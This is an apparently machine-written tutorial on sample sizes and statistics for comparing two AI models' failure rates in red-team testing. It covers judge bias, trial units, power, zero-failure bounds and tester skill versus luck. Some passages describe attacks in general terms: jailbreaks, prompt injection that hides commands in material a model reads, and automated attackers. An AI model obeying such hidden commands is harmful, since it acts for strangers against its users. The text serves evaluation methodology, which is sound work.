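# Sample Sizes for Comparing Two Models' Failure Rates When Tester Skill or Chance Decides the Outcome

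## What a red-team comparison of two models measures

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to find requests and tricks that make it misbehave. The model might give instructions for a crime, for example, or, as an email assistant, obey a command that a stranger hid in a message. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, describes red teaming as adversarial probing that identifies vulnerabilities, and leaves it out of the scope of its best-practice document on evaluation. Red teamers used to deliver mainly a list of attacks that worked. Many now also count those attacks, and developers use the counts to compare models. For instance, OpenAI wrote in its 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, some of which came from human red teaming.

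The number of attacks needed to support such a statement depends on what the counts measure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparisons of this kind often don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

Suppose a company wants to compare its chat model, A, with a possible replacement, B. It hires twenty testers and randomly assigns ten to each model. Every tester makes ten attempts, each in a fresh conversation and aimed at a goal from the company's list of forbidden requests, such as a working phishing page. Each scored attempt to make a model do something it should not is an adversarial trial, so there are 100 trials per model. The testers here are people, but a team or an attacking model can fill the same role. A judge decides whether each attempt worked. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for refusal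 phrases, or another language model. In this example, it counts 30 successes against A and 20 against B.

"30% against 20%" accurately describes the trials that were run, but the company wants to know whether B would also fail less often under attacks that nobody has made yet. That depends on each model's failure rate, *p*, which is the probability that a trial makes the model fail, for a stated population of testers and tasks. The gap, δ, is the difference between the two failure rates. Nobody can observe *p* or δ directly. Statisticians call such a quantity an estimand, and the number used to approximate it an estimate. The observed 30%, usually reported as an attack success rate, is an estimate.

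Chouldechova and colleagues use a clinical trial to explain how a measured result leads to a broader claim. Of the patients on a new treatment, 65% are alive after three years, against 40% on standard care. These figures describe only the trial's participants. Expecting the same advantage among other patients means inferring estimands (the survival rates in the wider population) from estimates (the rates in the trial), which needs statistical support. Calling the treatment superior goes further, because three-year survival leaves out side effects and cost. A claim that model B is safer than model A involves both steps, and the number of red-team trials affects only the statistical inference.

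### A failure rate needs more than a model

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate is not a property of the model. The rate changes with the method of attack or scoring, even when the model stays the same. To define a failure rate *p*, one has to state who attacks, which goals they pursue, how many attempts they get at each goal, and what counts as success.

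OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a test in which human red teamers and an automated attacker each attacked GPT-5.1 in the same set of scenarios. GPT-5.1's failure rate, the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded, was 13% against the humans and 84% against the automated attacker.

The choice of attack can even reverse a ranking. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that a model reads while it works. One test used a fixed set of attacks that red teamers had submitted to public competitions. Fable 5.1 failed on 0.1% of single attempts, and Anthropic's Opus 5 failed on 0.4%. Another test used Shade, an automated attacker that the security firm Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios. Fable 5.1 failed on 9.26% of Shade's attempts, and Opus 5 with its reasoning mode enabled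 failed on 2.68%. Both rankings can be correct because the tests measure failure rates against different attacks.

The rule for judging success can also change which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment that tested one jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safety training, on two Claude models. A rule-based judge put its success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the order reversed, with rates of 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

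### Conceptual coherence and measurement validity

When, then, does a comparison of two attack success rates mean anything? Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together suffice.

Conceptual coherence requires that the two estimands be worth comparing. In the clinical trial, nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, however many patients took part. Red-teaming studies have made similar comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one that reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one, both against a Llama 2 chat model. The experimenters had generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and scored the most promising, but had generated only one with the old method. Differences between testers can cause the same problem in a comparison of two models.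 If the company in the example had assigned experienced contractors to model A and staff volunteers to model B, its two rates would estimate different things, and ten thousand trials would not fix that. Randomly assigning testers to models keeps the two groups comparable on average.

Measurement validity requires that the observed rates measure the estimands. They may fail to do so if the goals are wrong for the purpose. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from a published benchmark and found that compliance would clearly break the relevant usage policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. The judge may also be wrong, which is especially harmful to a comparison when its errors differ between the two models. Suppose that two models each truly fail half the time, and that the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly.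 On one model it recognises 76% of the real failures and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless answers, so the expected observed rate is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46. On the other it recognises 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 0.60. The expected rates differ by 14 points although the models are equally safe, and the judge's overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. This example comes from Chouldechova and colleagues, with the error rates calculated here from their totals.

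### What counts as one trial

Evaluators have to define a trial before they can work out how many a comparison needs. A trial can be a single prompt, a conversation, or a campaign in which an attacker works on a model for days, and these are not fully interchangeable.

According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred probes, shaping each one by what the last revealed, has run one trial. The probes depend on one another, and the fiftieth is a different sort of attack from the first. A second trial must start over with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Counting each probe as a trial multiplies the sample size by the number of probes, and Kaur considers this the most likely way to misuse such statistics in the evaluator's favour. Evaluators are tempted to do this because the large numbers get reported. Anthropic writes that the contractor Trajectory Labs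 spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. Requests that build on one another within an attack are not separate trials, so the number of trials must be far below 6,500.

Even without adaptive attackers, the result depends on the unit counted. In the Shade test, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Fable 5.1 failed on 9.26% of the attempts, but it failed at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, or 78%. Kaur examines an older case in which a report mixed units. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 recorded a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The rate per response matters because users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

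The ten attempts per tester in the company's study are a middle case. Each begins in a fresh conversation, so the model carries nothing over from the previous attempt, but a tester who found a trick on the third attempt will probably use it on the fourth. It still makes sense to score the attempts separately, but they may not be ten independent pieces of evidence.

### Standard error, significance and power

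Suppose for the moment that they do. Even then, another 100 attacks on model A would rarely produce exactly 30 successes. The standard error measures this variation: it is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would average over many repetitions of the study. For a proportion p̂ observed in *n* independent trials, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

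SE = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points, for model A and 4.0 points for model B. The standard error of the gap combines the two as √(0.046² + 0.040²) = 0.061. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from −1.9 to 21.9 points. Intervals built this way contain the true gap in about 95 of every 100 studies. This interval is compatible both with B being far more robust than A and with no difference between them.

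The formula relies on an approximation that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using with fewer than a few hundred data points. The approximation does little harm in this example, where Newcombe's interval, which is designed for differences between two proportions, runs from −2.0 to 21.7 points. But it works badly when failures are rare. A model that resists all 100 attacks gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about its failure rate.

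In a significance test, the analyst uses the same arithmetic to decide whether to announce a gap. The analyst first sets a significance level, α, which is the probability of announcing a gap when none exists and is conventionally 5%. The analyst then divides the observed gap by its standard error, which gives z = 0.10 / 0.061 = 1.64. At the 5% level, the analyst announces a gap only if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Since 1.64 is between those values, the company cannot announce a gap.

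A nonsignificant difference between two models' failure rates does not show that the rates are equal. The study may have had low power, which is the probability of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists. Statisticians write power as 1 − β, where β is the probability of missing the gap. If the true failure rates were 30% and 20%, a study with 100 trials per model would reach significance only about 38% of the time. Planners commonly aim for 80%, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, computes the number of test items needed to reach that level. Low power is one reason to report the confidence interval as well as whether the result was significant. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) prefers confidence intervals to significance tests in general. If a study of this size observed rates of 30% and 20%, reporting only "not significant"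 would hide a possible gap of more than 20 points.

These tools account only for chance. The judge scored the two equally safe models at 46% and 60%, and with 1,000 trials on each, that spurious gap would be more than six standard errors from zero. More trials make a biased comparison look more certain without reducing the bias.

### These testers, or testers in general

The formula for the standard error treats the 100 attacks on model A as independent. They came from ten people.

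Those ten people could have produced 30 successes in two different ways. In one, all the testers are equally able, and every attempt has a 30% chance of working. In the other, three testers know a technique that always works on A, and the remaining seven know nothing that works. The results table would show 30 out of 100 in either case.

If the testers are equally able, the result of a repeat study will vary with a standard error of about 4.6 points, whether the company recalls the same ten testers or hires ten others. If three of the ten know a technique that always works and the other seven never succeed, the standard error depends on whom the company invites. The same ten people will score 30 every time, so the standard error is zero. Ten new people from a population in which 30% know the technique may include one who knows it, or six. The standard error is then √(0.30 × 0.70 / 10) = 0.145,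 or 14.5 points, because each tester's ten attempts all have the same outcome and the study has in effect only ten observations. The textbook figure of 4.6 points is therefore too large for a conclusion about these testers and far too small for a conclusion about testers in general. If B's 20 successes also came from two testers who always succeed and eight who never do, the standard error of the gap for testers in general is about 19 points, so the observed ten-point difference provides almost no information about testers in general.

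A conclusion about a fixed panel is thus a different claim from one about the population it represents, even when both rest on the same data. Evaluators of ordinary benchmarks face the same choice with questions in place of testers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all potential questions like them. *New Report*, the announcement of that work by NIST, the US standards institute, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population of questions. Miller focuses on the wider population, treating the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population". He also accounts for grouping among questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model's answers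 about one passage tend to be right or wrong together, much as attacks by one tester may succeed or fail together. Allowing for this raised the standard error on real data from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

The claim a red-team comparison should aim for depends on how the result will be used. A company with a permanent in-house team may only want to know whether that team finds the new model harder to break. A claim about that fixed panel is enough, provided the same people attack both models; otherwise, differences between the two groups of testers are mixed with differences between the models. A public statement that B is safer than A also covers attackers outside the company's team. It therefore requires a claim about a population of attackers, and whoever makes it needs to specify that population, since contractors who answered a job advertisement are not a random sample of the people who will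 attack the model after release. The same problem applies to automated attackers, because one attacking model run 8,000 times is still one tester.

For the wider claim, the effective sample size depends on the skill share, the fraction of the variation in outcomes that comes from lasting differences between testers. If the skill share is close to zero, the company has a sample of about 100 for each model, the number of trials; if it is close to one, the sample is about ten, the number of testers.

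## How many trials are needed when outcomes are pure chance

In the simplest case, testers make no difference. Every attack on model A succeeds with probability p_A and every attack on model B with probability p_B, whoever makes it, and no attack affects the outcome of another. The skill share is then zero, and only the number of trials matters. Real red teaming rarely fits this description, but adjustments for differences between testers start from the sample size calculated for this case.

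### The sample-size formula

If each model receives *n* trials, the standard error of the observed gap is

SE = √( [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / n )

At the 5% level, the analyst announces a gap when the observed one is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short of that threshold about half the time, and the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true gap has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed estimate exceeds a point 0.84 standard errors below its average 80% of the time. The true gap δ must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives the number of trials per model:

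n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / δ²

Here z₁₋α/₂ is 1.96, set by the significance level, and z₁₋β is 0.84, set by the power. The significance level is two-sided, meaning the analyst would report a gap in either direction.

If the two models' failure rates are 10% and 5%, the bracket is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.1375, and δ² is 0.0025. The squared sum of the two *z* values is 7.85, so *n* = 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 432 trials per model and 864 in all. Raising the power to 90% would take 578 per model. Medical researchers plan trials in the same way. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives an example in which 5% and 10% of patients need further surgery after two treatments for broken ankles, and the comparison requires 433 patients per treatment. Its formula is slightly different because it bases the significance threshold on the average of the two rates.

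The company that observed failure rates of 30% and 20% would have needed 291 trials per model, rather than the 100 it ran, to detect a true gap of that size with 80% power.

Because δ is squared, detecting smaller gaps takes many more trials. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7.5%, half the improvement in the first calculation, takes about 2,000 trials per model.

### Rare failures

Developers often describe an improvement as a proportion, for instance by saying that a new model fails half as often. When p_B is half of p_A, the formula for 80% power simplifies to roughly

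n = 47 / p_A − 39

This gives 432 trials per model for comparing failure rates of 10% and 5%, about 4,670 for 1% and 0.5%, and about 47,000 for 0.1% and 0.05%. Each tenfold drop in the failure rates makes the variance about ten times smaller but the squared gap a hundred times smaller, so the study needs roughly ten times as many trials.

The number of failures the study has to observe hardly changes as the failure rates fall. The expected counts are 43 and 22 when the rates are 10% and 5%, and 47 and 23 when they are 1% and 0.5%. Detecting a halving of the failure rate therefore takes 65 to 70 failures in total, and most of the effort in a comparison goes into collecting them.

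The same scaling applies to estimating a single rate. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) uses the standard formula to show that estimating a rate to within 40% of its value takes about 220 trials if the rate is 10%, 2,400 if it is 1% and 24,000 if it is 0.1%. The paper also shows that if a planner instead fixes the margin of error at four percentage points and expects a rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a sample of three trials, and the resulting interval contains the true rate 0.3% of the time.

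### What existing test suites can detect

Many published safety tests are far smaller than this. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report that commonly used sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often run only a subset, sometimes as few as 40. With 40 trials per model, a study has 80% power only for gaps of about 30 points or more, such as 65% against 35%. With 500 trials per model, it has the same power for a gap of about nine points when failure rates are near 50%. Beyer and colleagues calculate that key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive if the paper had used only public datasets.

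Kaur audited eight evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each and found that none had at least an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to tell 1% from 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

These figures are for a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and needs about 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power. The two-sided test needs about 4,670, so its power at each of these sizes would be lower still. For a more common failure, whose rate falls from 8% to 4%, four of the eight suites have enough prompts.

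Kaur's audit assumes the same failure rates for every suite, basing them on published estimates rather than measuring them. The table therefore shows what a test of each size could detect if models failed at those rates. It does not rank the suites, which measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model may wrongly refuse, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. If the attacks were strong enough to make one model fail 10% of the time and the other 5%, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be enough to detect the difference.

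The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. If they aren't, scores can vary much more. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports that a model's score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. However, a paired analysis of two models' answers to the same prompts can need fewer trials than the formula gives.

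### When a model never fails

After *n* attacks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this approximation, called the rule of three, in 1983. A model with a failure rate of *p* resists *n* attacks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the largest *p* for which this probability is at least 5%, so it satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

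For 0 failures in 520 trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.58% on the failure rate. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 trials. This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on the high side. The usual two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side and runs from 0 to 0.71%. Reports of "at most 0.57%" and "0 to 0.71%" can therefore come from the same data.

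The bound applies only to failures that the evaluation could have detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms when they report none. If a red-team judge recognises only 76% of real failures, like one of the judges in the earlier example of biased scoring, then 0 recorded failures in 520 trials gives an upper bound on the true rate of 0.574% / 0.76, or about 0.76%. If the attacks are weak, the bound is still correct, but only for the failure rate under weak attacks.

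### Bounding one rate and comparing two

Showing that a model's failure rate is low is easier than showing that it is lower than another model's. Kaur calculates the sample sizes needed to support several claims about a single model with no observed failures. The table below lists them alongside the sample size that the sample-size formula gives for comparing two models.

| Claim | Rate 1% | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.01% | Rate 0.001% |
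|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clean record is 2 times as likely at half this rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean record | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| A clean record is 10 times as likely at half this rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| A clean record is 100 times as likely at half this rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
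| The study has 80% power to detect a halving from this rate (trials per model) | 4,670 | 47,000 | 471,000 | 4.7 million |

A model that fails on 1% of trials has a 25% chance of completing 138 trials without a failure, and a model that fails on 0.5% has a 50% chance. A clean record is therefore twice as likely at the lower rate, so seeing one should double a reader's odds that the true rate is 0.5% rather than 1%.

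Existing suites can support useful claims of this sort about failures that occur about 1% of the time. Seven of Kaur's eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model with a 1% failure rate below 5%. A model with a 0.1% failure rate, however, would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time, and would pass every prompt in a suite of 2,100 12% of the time. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that an evaluator could run. Even if none of those trials produced a failure, the result could not double the odds in favour of safety if the failure rate in question were below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for such rare failures, although stronger attackers can extract more evidence from each trial.

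Bounding a failure rate can take more than 299 trials, because that number controls only the risk of passing a bad model. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would need a rate of about 0.07%. An evaluator who expects a few failures needs a larger sample and has to test the observed rate against the limit. NIST's statistics handbook gives the formula for testing one rate against a fixed standard. Showing that a model with a true rate of 5% differs from a standard of 10% takes about 238 trials, before a small correction because failures come in whole numbers. Comparing it with another model that fails 10% of the time takes 432 trials on each, because the other model's rate is also uncertain.

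Clean records for both models do not show that they are equally safe. Suppose that A and B each resist all 520 attacks. If A fails on average once in 500 trials and B once in 50,000, their chances of a clean record were 35% and 99%. The study would then produce two clean records about a third of the time, even though A fails a hundred times as often. Newcombe's interval for the difference in failure rates runs from −0.73 to 0.73 percentage points. A company that considers a one-point difference unimportant could reasonably call the models equivalent, but one concerned with failure rates around one in a thousand has learned almost nothing about which to choose.

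Replacing an estimate of zero with a small positive one does not settle which of two models fails less often. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object that the rule of three gives a worst case, which is a poor basis for comparing options. They propose estimating the risk after *n* trials without an event as 2/(5n). In one example, a hospital recorded two complications in 500 insertions of feeding tubes, a rate of 0.4%, and then none in 125 insertions under a new policy. Their estimate for the new policy is 0.32%, which they take as a sign of reduced risk. But if the risk had stayed at 0.4%, there would still have been a 61% chance of no complications in 125 insertions. The method is even less suitable when neither model has failed, because the estimates then depend only on the number of trials. A model with no failures in 520 trials would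 get an estimate of 0.08%, and one with none in 250 would get 0.16%, so the model tested more would always look safer.

### Intervals for small counts

The sample-size formula, like the usual confidence interval, uses the normal approximation, which assumes that estimates from repeated studies follow a bell curve. The assumption is reasonable when the expected counts are 43 failures for one model and 22 for the other, but not when a study yields only a few failures.

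Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed how often the usual 95% interval contains the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% with 592. The drop occurs because failures come in whole numbers. When a study observes exactly one failure, the upper end of the interval is about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% with 591 trials and just below it with 592. The extra trial therefore makes the interval miss the true rate in all studies with exactly one failure, which are 15% of the total. Many textbooks allow the normal approximation behind this interval when the expected number of failures is at least five, but Brown and colleagues show that the interval may then contain the true rate only 87.5% of the time.

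The problem extends beyond very rare failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* simulated true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and nominal 95% intervals from 100 trials contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

Three kinds of interval work better. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, excludes a candidate rate only if a count at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, would have had a probability below 2.5%. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but recalculates the standard error for each candidate rate instead of using the observed rate, so it does not shrink to nothing when the count is zero. Its limits are

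( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

To compute a Bayesian interval, the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution representing their beliefs about the failure rate before the study, and updates it with the data. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the updated distribution after *S* failures in *n* trials is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *n* − *S*. The middle 95% of that distribution is the 95% interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends either Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model.

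The methods give these 95% intervals for a model with no failures in 520 trials and for one with four:

| Method | 0 of 520 | 4 of 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 0.02% to 1.52% |
| Exact | 0% to 0.71% | 0.21% to 1.96% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.73% | 0.30% to 1.96% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.005% to 0.71% | 0.31% to 1.95% |

The choice of method matters more when the analyst compares the two models. The normal approximation puts the gap at 0.77 points with *z* = 2.01, which is barely significant at the 5% level. But it treats the failure rate of the model with no failures as known to be zero. Newcombe's interval, which combines the two Wilson intervals, runs from −0.10 to 1.96 points and so includes zero.

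Fisher's exact test shows how weak the evidence is. If the models were equally safe, each of the four failures would be about equally likely to occur on either one, and all four would occur on the same model 12.4% of the time, well above the 5% threshold. With equal numbers of trials, the test needs a split of at least six failures to none to reach that threshold. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* calls the test too cautious for small samples and favors drawing many pairs of failure rates from the two models' Bayesian posterior distributions and examining the differences. With uniform priors, this gives a 96.9% probability that the model with four failures has the higher rate. The other 3.1% of the distribution of differences lies below zero, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval just includes zero.

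That result depends on the prior. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. It raises the probability to 98.5%, and the 95% interval now excludes zero. Statisticians regard both priors as nearly neutral, yet the choice between them determines whether an analyst would report a gap.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that no neutral prior exists when the count is zero, and that analysts should use what they know. In their example, a new dye for medical scans caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the reaction rate at 1.8%. Because the old dye caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, Winkler and colleagues chose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the new dye's rate was below 0.75%. With this prior, the upper bound fell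 to 0.11%.

A developer could use an older model's record as a prior in the same way, which may be sensible for closely related models. But most of the reduction from 1.8% to 0.11% came from assuming that the new dye resembled the old one. A comparison of two models tests whether they resemble each other, so a sceptical reader has no reason to assume that they do. An analyst who uses such a prior should therefore also report the raw counts and the result under a uniform prior, so that readers can see how much the trials contributed.

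## What counts as skill and what counts as luck

Comparing failure rates of 10% and 5% takes 432 trials per model only if every tester has the same chance of success. If testers differ, the number of trials also depends on the skill share, and calculating that share requires exact definitions of skill and luck.

### The skill share

Suppose that tester *i* makes the model fail with probability *pᵢ* on each trial, and that these probabilities average *p* across the population of testers. Pick a tester at random, let that person make one attempt, and record a 1 if it succeeds and a 0 if it does not. The record has variance p(1 − p), which the law of total variance splits into two parts:

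p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

Var(pᵢ) is the variance of the testers' success probabilities, and it is the skill component. E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] is the variance that remains in a single tester's outcomes, averaged over testers, and it is the luck component. The skill share is the skill component as a fraction of the total:

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / [p(1 − p)]

If attacks succeed 10% of the time on average, the total variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. When every tester has a 10% chance, Var(pᵢ) is zero and all of the variance comes from luck. When one tester in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, Var(pᵢ) is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, so all of the variance comes from skill. The table adds two populations between these extremes.

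| Population of testers | Skill component | Luck component | ρ | Chance of a second success after a first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed 10% of the time | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 10% |
| Half succeed 5% of the time, half 15% | 0.0025 | 0.0875 | 0.03 | 12.5% |
| One in ten succeeds 55% of the time, the rest 5% | 0.0225 | 0.0675 | 0.25 | 32.5% |
| One in ten always succeeds, the rest never | 0.09 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

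The last column shows another way to read ρ, as the correlation between two attempts by the same tester. If a randomly chosen tester's first attempt works, the next one works with probability p + ρ(1 − p).

Testers can differ widely in skill even when the skill share is low. In the population with ρ = 0.25, the experts are eleven times as likely to succeed as everyone else, but luck accounts for three quarters of the variance. Large differences in skill produce an even lower ρ when failures are rare. If one tester in ten succeeds on 10% of attempts and the rest never succeed, the failure rate is 1% and ρ is only 0.09.

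### Where definitions of luck disagree

The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin popularised a continuum between luck and skill in *The Success Equation* (2012), with roulette near the luck end and tennis near the skill end. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) expressed the continuum as a formula in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. They define skill as the stable attributes of a person or product, and luck as randomness independent of those attributes. The luck share, *F*, is the fraction of the variance in outcomes that remains among cases with equal skill, so the skill share, ρ, is 1 − *F*.

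A forecaster who knew everyone's skill perfectly would achieve an R², a standard measure of predictive accuracy, equal to the skill share. Real forecasters know less. Martin and colleagues' best model for predicting how widely links spread on Twitter explained 48% of the variance, and they could not rule out that better data would explain more. An evaluator who predicted red-team success from testers' qualifications would have the same problem, because any skill the qualifications missed would look like luck. The formula for ρ avoids this by using each tester's own success probability, which reflects all lasting differences between testers, whatever their cause.

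Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, use information in place of variance. They define the returns to skill in a game as

I(outcome; player) / H(outcome)

Here H is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how uncertain it is, and I is the amount by which knowing the player reduces that uncertainty. Luck is 1 minus the ratio I/H. This ratio equals ρ for the two extreme populations in the table, at 0 and 1, and is 0.24 for the population with ρ = 0.25. The two definitions therefore give similar results in this example, but ρ is more convenient because sample-size formulas use variances.

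Gilbert and Wells define luck to include dice rolls, unpredictable choices, fluctuations in a player's performance and the random assignment of opponents. They reject a narrower definition that includes only events outside any player's control, such as dice rolls, because rock-paper-scissors would then involve no luck, although novices often beat experienced players.

Poker shows how far the narrow and broad definitions can differ. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, analysed 150,000 hands played against the poker program DeepStack. They estimated that the cards alone typically explained between 0 and 2% of the variance in a player's profit per hand. They do not conclude that poker is almost pure skill, because the same cards can win or lose money depending on how both sides play them. Most of the variance came from the players' unpredictable choices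 and how those choices combined with the cards. In a simpler example, a player and a machine both choose rock, paper or scissors at random. None of the machine's moves favours either side on average, so the machine's random moves explain none of the variance, even though the player has no control over the result.

In red teaming, the random seed that a model uses to generate its answer is like the cards dealt in a card game. A seed that leads the model to comply with one harmful request may lead it to refuse another. Averaged over many prompts, hardly any seed would be luckier than the rest, so a measure of luck based only on these averages would wrongly attribute almost nothing to the model's randomness. Counting everything except lasting differences between testers as luck avoids this mistake.

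The share of variance due to skill also depends on whether the unit is a single attempt or a total over many. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, in *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games*, judge a game by how widely its players' ratings are spread. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker*, a summary of their research, reports that poker falls below 50% skill, but that skill prevails after about a hundred games. Luck also partly averages out in testers' totals, so if ρ is 0.25 for single attempts, skill accounts for 77% of the variance in totals from ten attempts each. Gilbert and Wells use the same reasoning to explain why Mauboussin, who measured whole seasons, found a lot of luck in American football, which has a short season. When they measured single matches, they found larger differences in skill between football teams than between teams in the other three sports they studied.

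Even for single matches, their two measures of luck give different figures. For the 2015 football season, luck's share was 91% when they measured wins and losses, and 65% when they modelled an unobserved performance score behind each result. Only a share calculated from successes and failures can go directly into formulas for comparing failure rates.

### Testers who do not fit the formula

The formula assumes that each tester has one fixed chance of success. Suppose instead that ten testers are equally able, but one happens to find a trick just before the study begins. The trick works in all ten of that tester's attempts, and nobody else succeeds. The results are the same as if one tester in ten had always been an expert. The find is hard to classify under the definition that Martin and colleagues use, because the tester's knowledge of the trick is stable but was acquired by chance. For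 planning a comparison, it should count as skill, because the ten successes have a single cause and ten more attempts by the same tester would not show how often other people find such tricks.

To learn whether a tester found the trick by luck, an evaluator would have to run the same tester again from the start. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, whereas a language model can produce independent answers to the same question. An evaluator can therefore restart an attacking model many times and count how often it finds the trick, but cannot do this with a person.

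Improvement from learning during the study can also be counted as luck. Suppose every tester succeeds on 5% of the first five attempts and 15% of the next five. The testers do not differ from one another, so ρ is zero even though they all improved. Gilbert and Wells had this problem with data from a board-game website, where assuming fixed skill would have overstated luck. They reduced the error by using only players who had already played 150 to 250 games, whose skill was probably changing slowly.

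*Skill vs. Chance Quantification and Relative Ranking* (Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues, 2024) treats improvement as the sign of skill. It models players' later win rates from their earlier win rates and the number of games they have played, and its score emphasises learning over initial performance. This may help a regulator decide whether a game is gambling, but it suits red teaming poorly, because a veteran who breaks the model on every attempt cannot improve. When evaluators expect testers to learn, they should fix the number of attempts per tester and report it. In the example, the failure rate is 5% if testers stop after five attempts and 10% if they make ten.

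Persistence can look like skill when evaluators count goals reached. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, a tester who makes up to 50 attempts at a goal reaches it 99.5% of the time, while a tester with the same skill per attempt who gives up after five reaches it 41% of the time. But if the trial is a whole campaign and testers decide when to stop, persistence raises the chance that a trial succeeds, so differences in persistence belong in the skill component.

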